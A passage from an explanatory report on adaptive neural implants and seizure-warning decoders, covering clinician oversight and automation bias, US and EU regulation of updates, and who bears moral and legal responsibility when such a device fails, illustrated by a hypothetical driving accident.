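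ADAPT-PD provides little evidence about either patient. It excluded people who scored above 25 on a standard depression questionnaire, and its device responded to a signal that tracks movement symptoms. Its pause button worked well for people who could soon feel whether pausing had been a good idea.

### Whether a clinician in the loop secures control

A clinician's review of an automatic device's settings secures human control only if the clinician would notice a bad setting and change it. Hospitals and manufacturers may cite such reviews to answer worries about these devices. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists reasons to doubt that human supervision works this way, drawn from work on weapons and automated driving. Operators often have too little time and incomplete information, the way a system presents information can bias them,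 and people tend to accept passively what an automated system proposes.

A neurologist at a clinic visit has more time than a soldier or a driver, so the first of these problems is less acute, but the others remain. *Many roads lead to Rome* takes its title from the complaint that artificial intelligence "only shows me one road". A program that recommends only one DBS setting gives the neurologist nothing to compare it with. Marks and colleagues recommend regular review of what the device senses, partly because people who supervise automatic systems can become complacent and lose the skills they would need to take over.

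Deferring to software can still be good for patients. Suppose a neurologist working alone would choose a poor setting for 15 patients in 100, and a program would do so for 10. If she accepts every recommendation, 10 patients get a poor setting, five fewer than without the program. If she checks each one independently and catches six of the program's ten mistakes, without rejecting any good settings, only four patients do. She signs all 100 settings in both cases, so a hospital that measured human control by counting signatures would miss that she contributed nothing in the first.

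ADAPT-PD gives mixed evidence on whether clinicians defer to the presets. They left the timing at the manufacturer's presets for about two-thirds of patients, which could be deference. It could also be good judgement, because they had tested the response in the clinic and may have found no reason to change the timing. Clinicians did intervene when patients had problems, and the FDA counted 183 visits at which they reprogrammed stimulation to deal with side effects. But these were specialists in a closely monitored trial, and a busy clinic may not be able to offer so many visits.

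Researchers could test how much the presets matter by randomly assigning different presets to clinics, all within a range known to be safe. If the final settings followed the presets, the manufacturer would in effect be choosing them, even though a clinician had approved every one, whereas similar final settings across clinics would mean that clinicians were choosing them to suit their patients.

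## Regulation and responsibility for harm

A manufacturer usually needs a regulator's permission to sell a neural implant or to change the algorithm inside one. If the implant contributes to an injury, that permission can affect whom the patient may sue. The United States and the European Union (EU) differ sharply on this.

### Approval and updates in the United States

The FDA places implants such as the RNS System and deep brain stimulators in class III, its highest-risk class. To sell one, a manufacturer needs premarket approval, which requires reasonable assurance, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective. Many lower-risk devices need only 510(k) clearance, for which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

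After approval, the manufacturer has to ask the FDA again before making a change that affects safety or effectiveness. This is slow for a decoder that engineers want to retrain every few months, so in 2022 Congress allowed predetermined change control plans. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), such a plan describes the intended changes, their expected impact, and how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them. If the FDA accepts the plan when it approves the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

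The FDA therefore reviews a method for producing future algorithms before they exist, and how well this protects patients depends on how strict the plan is. A plan sets a real limit if it requires, for example, a sensitivity of at least 75%, but not if it allows any "improvement in performance". The statute lets the FDA demand such performance requirements, new labelling, and notification if the device stops working as intended, but it does not make the manufacturer ask patients for consent to each update.

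The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives manufacturers nonbinding guidance on devices that act by themselves. It recommends that they plan for changes in a patient's response as the disease progresses, and for users who trust the automation too much, monitor it less closely or lose the skill to take over. Parts of the guidance may apply to neurostimulators, but it does not cover issues such as their long-term use. It also makes no specific recommendations on machine learning, and advises manufacturers to discuss that with the agency.

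American law comes closest to requiring explanations in its rules on clinical decision support software, which helps clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment. Since 2016, such software has been exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

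A decoder cannot qualify for this exemption from regulation, however well its developers can explain it. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that the exemption excludes software that analyses a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system, and an implant's recordings are such a signal. This would explain why NeuroPace needed approval for ECoG Assistant, even though a neurologist can open and check every recording it flags. A seizure warning is also ineligible because its user is a patient, and the exemption covers only software for health professionals.

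The FDA revised its interpretation of the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026). National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. A program that suggested one stimulation setting from a patient's symptom scores might benefit, but one that also analysed her beta power would not. No general American rule therefore requires a decoder to be explainable. The FDA decides what it wants to know about each device when it reviews the application.

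### European rules and their changing dates

In the EU, a manufacturer takes an implant to a notified body, a testing organisation designated by a national authority. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the notified body examines the clinical evidence and the manufacturer's quality system. After the device goes on sale, the manufacturer must keep collecting safety data and report serious incidents. It also needs enough financial cover for claims over defective devices.

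The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI in any medical device that needs a notified body's assessment. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* describes this classification as settled since lawmakers agreed on amendments in May 2026. But the Act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce outputs from its inputs, and its recitals exclude systems that only follow rules people have written. The Act covers a learned speech decoder but may not cover adaptive DBS with thresholds set by a clinician.

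Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and any changes the developer has planned. They must also describe any features that help explain an output, but the Act does not require an explanation for every output. This is close to what clinicians asked for in interviews.

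The information goes to deployers, meaning people and organisations that use the system professionally, so a hospital would receive it and a patient might not. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but only for a separate list of uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. It does not cover AI that is high-risk because it is in a medical device.

Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too readily, disregard its output and stop it safely. The article doesn't require anyone to approve each action, so a closed-loop implant could comply through the kinds of limits, off switch and fallback settings that give people control over adaptive DBS.

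These duties do not apply to implants yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed them by a year for AI in medical devices, to 2 August 2028. A decoder already on sale by then will be subject to them only if its design later changes significantly.

The EU may also narrow these duties before they take effect. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* explains that machinery makers won a full exemption from the direct application of the Act. Makers of medical devices got a weaker concession. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a new provision under which the European Commission must specify, by 2 August 2027, which duties it will limit because other EU law already protects people at least as well. These could include the duties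 in Articles 13 and 14. The Medical Device Regulation already has detailed rules on instructions for use, so the Commission could easily find overlap with Article 13. Overlap with Article 14 would be harder to show, because the Regulation has no comparable article on human oversight.

On 16 December 2025, the Commission separately proposed a revision of the Medical Device Regulation that might go further and free devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements altogether, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026). The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants to remove duplicate requirements, have the Commission write rules tailored to AI devices, and allow some updates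 without a full new assessment. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices.

TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, objected that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the worry is reasonable for a decoder that changes often. The committee's position is not law, because the full Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text.

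UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers implants and wearable devices, from research to disposal, and calls for informed consent and protection of mental privacy. It is not legally binding. Member states must submit it to their national authorities and report on what they have done, but they do not have to change their laws, and a patient cannot sue a manufacturer for ignoring the Recommendation.

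### Moral responsibility, negligence and product liability

A person is morally responsible for a harm if it is fair to blame them for it. Most philosophers think this requires that the person had some control over what happened and could have known it might happen.

A clinician is professionally negligent in the legal sense if she owed a patient a duty of care, took less care than a competent colleague would have, and injured the patient as a result. A court can find her negligent even if she meant well and did her best.

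Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm that a defective product causes. In the EU, the patient does not have to show that anyone was careless. American states also hold manufacturers liable for defects in manufacture, design and warnings, but in many of them the test for a design or warning defect is close to whether the company acted reasonably.

Liability and blame do not always go together. A manufacturer may owe compensation for a fault that no engineer could reasonably have prevented, and a neurologist who never reads her patients' recordings is to blame for that even if nobody is harmed.

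### The responsibility-gap argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn create a "responsibility gap". Applied to an implant, the argument runs as follows:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen and controlled what caused it.
2. Nobody could have foreseen the particular output of a learned decoder that led to the harm.
3. Nobody could have controlled that output when it occurred.
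4. So nobody is to blame for the harm.

The argument does not distinguish between predicting a particular harm and foreseeing that kind of harm. An engineer may be unable to predict when a decoder will miss a seizure, but she knows from her own tests that it will miss about one in five. Similarly, a man who drives through a village at twice the speed limit cannot predict which child will step into the road, but he is still to blame if he hits one. Being able to foresee that kind of harm is usually enough for blame.

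The developer and the clinician also had some control, although no one controls each output. The developer chose to release the decoder, the clinician chose to offer it, and both could have set limits or waited. Both knew about the uncertainty when they acted. The tracing condition of meaningful human control requires someone in this position.

This reply shows that people are responsible for the decision to use the decoder, but not that they decided badly. If the benefits were worth the risk, the tests were sound and the patient knew the odds, a missed seizure may be nobody's fault, much like a rare side effect of a well-tested drug. That is a reason to compensate patients without looking for someone to blame.

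The gap argument is more convincing when the relevant knowledge is divided between people. The engineer may understand how an update changes the decoder but know nothing about the patient's life, while the neurologist knows that the patient drives but has never heard of the update. Each could truthfully say that she did not foresee the accident. But they could have arranged to share what they knew, and whoever should have arranged this is responsible for the failure to do so. Tavallaii and colleagues similarly say that before implanting a decoder, a surgeon should know what monitoring would catch a decline that might otherwise go unnoticed, who is responsible for that monitoring and what the plan is if the decoder does get worse.

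### A seizure without a warning

Suppose a woman has an advisory implant that the FDA approved together with a change control plan. (No such device is on the market.) She has had no seizures for fourteen months, longer than her licensing authority requires, so she may drive. She never drives while the warning light is on.

The plan lets the manufacturer raise the warning threshold as long as sensitivity stays at or above 65%. An update cuts the time in warning from 25% to 15%, which spares an average user 72 hours of warnings a month, but lowers sensitivity from 80% to 70%. The warning light is now off 85% of the time, up from 75%, and 30% of seizures occur while it is off, up from 20%. If a user's seizure rate has not changed, a seizure is about a third more likely during an hour with the light off than it was before the update.

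The manufacturer emails hospitals a notice headed "Fewer unnecessary warnings", with the new sensitivity in a table near the end. At the patient's hospital, the notice goes to a shared inbox and nobody forwards it. Three weeks later she has a seizure while driving, with the warning light off. She hits a wall and breaks her hip.

| Party | What each owed | What would count against them |
|---|---|---|
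| Patient | To follow the driving rules, report seizures and stay off the road during warnings | Hiding a recent seizure |
| Neurologist | To explain that seizures can come without a warning, and to review her advice when the device changes | Telling the patient that the light made driving safe |
| Hospital | To make someone responsible for update notices and for checking recordings | Leaving notices in an inbox nobody reads |
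| Manufacturer | To keep to the plan, test the update, explain its effects and monitor the results | Advertising fewer warnings while burying the extra missed seizures |

The patient met her obligations. She accepted some risk by driving, but she relied on a figure that had changed without her knowledge. If she had hidden a seizure from her doctor, many American states would reduce her compensation in proportion to her fault.

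The neurologist's original advice was sound if she had told the patient that one seizure in five would come without a warning. But she knew the manufacturer could update the device, and a competent neurologist in her position might have asked how they would hear about changes. The hospital did worse because it left an inbox unread, an ordinary failure unrelated to the decoder's complexity.

The manufacturer may have been right to make the update, since many users would welcome three fewer days of warnings a month. But it knew that some users drive, and it could have shown a short message on the patient's display. In most American states, a manufacturer can meet its legal duty to warn by informing the doctor, who is supposed to tell the patient. That doctrine suits prescription drugs, but it is harder to defend when the manufacturer sends new software straight to the patient's device.

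The patient also has to show that the update caused the crash. Raising the threshold only removes warnings, so the old version would have caught 10 of every 30 seizures the new version misses. On those figures alone, the old version had a one-in-three chance of warning her, which falls short of the "more likely than not" standard that civil courts usually apply. An engineer could check whether it would have warned her by running it on the recording from that afternoon, but the manufacturer probably holds both the old software and the recording.

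### Suing the manufacturer in the United States

The main obstacle to an American claim against the manufacturer is *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 Supreme Court decision. A doctor was widening Charles Riegel's blocked artery with a balloon catheter and inflated the catheter beyond the pressure limit on its label. It burst, and Riegel needed emergency surgery. He and his wife sued under New York law, claiming among other things that Medtronic had designed and labelled the catheter badly.

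The catheter had premarket approval. A federal statute bars states from imposing requirements on a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that premarket approval imposes such federal requirements and that a state's rules on negligence and product liability count as state requirements. Federal law therefore pre-empted, or overrode, the Riegels' claims. A patient can still bring a "parallel" claim, in which the state duty matches a federal one that the manufacturer broke. In 1996, the Court had allowed claims over a pacemaker lead that reached the market through 510(k) clearance.

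In the driving case, *Riegel* would probably block a claim that the manufacturer should have chosen a lower threshold, since the plan allowed the one it used. It would probably also block a claim that the manufacturer should have displayed an extra warning, if the approved labelling did not require one. The patient would have a better chance if the company had broken the plan, for instance by skipping a required test or letting sensitivity fall to 60%, but she would have to show that the breach caused the crash. Courts disagree about whether a patient can sue a manufacturer for failing to report earlier injuries to the FDA.

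The Court in *Riegel* relied on the FDA's detailed review of the device itself. It did not have to consider change control plans, under which the agency reviews the limits and test methods but never sees the final algorithm. The manufacturer can argue that the FDA approved the plan and that the plan permitted the change, while the patient can argue that the agency never decided whether this threshold was safe enough for drivers. The manufacturer's argument seems more likely to succeed if the plan sets precise limits than if it is vague.

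Supporters of pre-emption point out that a jury sees the injured person but not the patients who benefited from the device, while the FDA considers both. With a seizure-warning implant, a jury would hear about one missed seizure but not about the thousands of unneeded warnings that other users avoided. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in her dissent that Congress passed the statute to protect patients from dangerous devices, not to take away their right to sue. Oddly, the party that knows most about an update may also be the hardest to sue.

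*Riegel* does not protect the neurologist or the hospital from negligence claims. The patient would probably sue the hospital over the unread notice, and the hospital might have to pay for an accident that the manufacturer's poorly written notice helped cause.

### Suing the manufacturer in the European Union

In the EU, approval does not block a claim in this way. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and member states must pass laws implementing it by the same date. If a country misses that deadline, a patient generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. She would depend on a national court to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible.

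The directive treats software as a product, whether it is inside a device or separate. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise after the sale if they result from updates it controls or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Devices on sale before the deadline stay under the 1985 directive unless someone later modifies them substantially. An update that the manufacturer planned and assessed from the start may not count as a substantial modification, so people with older implants could have weaker rights than people who receive the same software in a new implant.

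A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Nobody is entitled to expect a warning before every seizure, so a sensitivity of 70% does not in itself make the implant defective. The patient has a better argument that they should have been told when the implant became less sensitive. Courts also consider how a manufacturer presents and labels its product, and a person who relies on a safety device can reasonably expect that information. The manufacturer would answer that it had told the hospital.

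The rules on evidence would help the patient most. Once she has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. She could ask for the recording and for the old version of the decoder to be tested on it. If the manufacturer refused a disclosure order, the court would presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. A decoder's opacity can therefore help the patient in court, whereas under older rules it would mostly have protected the manufacturer.

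National law still governs negligence by the neurologist or the hospital, which the directive does not cover. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

A claim against a manufacturer is worth little if the company no longer exists. *The Interplay of Computing, Ethics, and Policy in Brain-Computer Interface Design* (Ugur, Pothukuchi and Bhattacharjee, 2024) gives uncertainty over liability as one reason trial participants had to have implants removed after the makers went out of business. Some of the participants had offered to take on all the risk themselves. The European requirement of financial cover may leave money for people who have already been injured, but it does not provide anyone to maintain other patients' implants.
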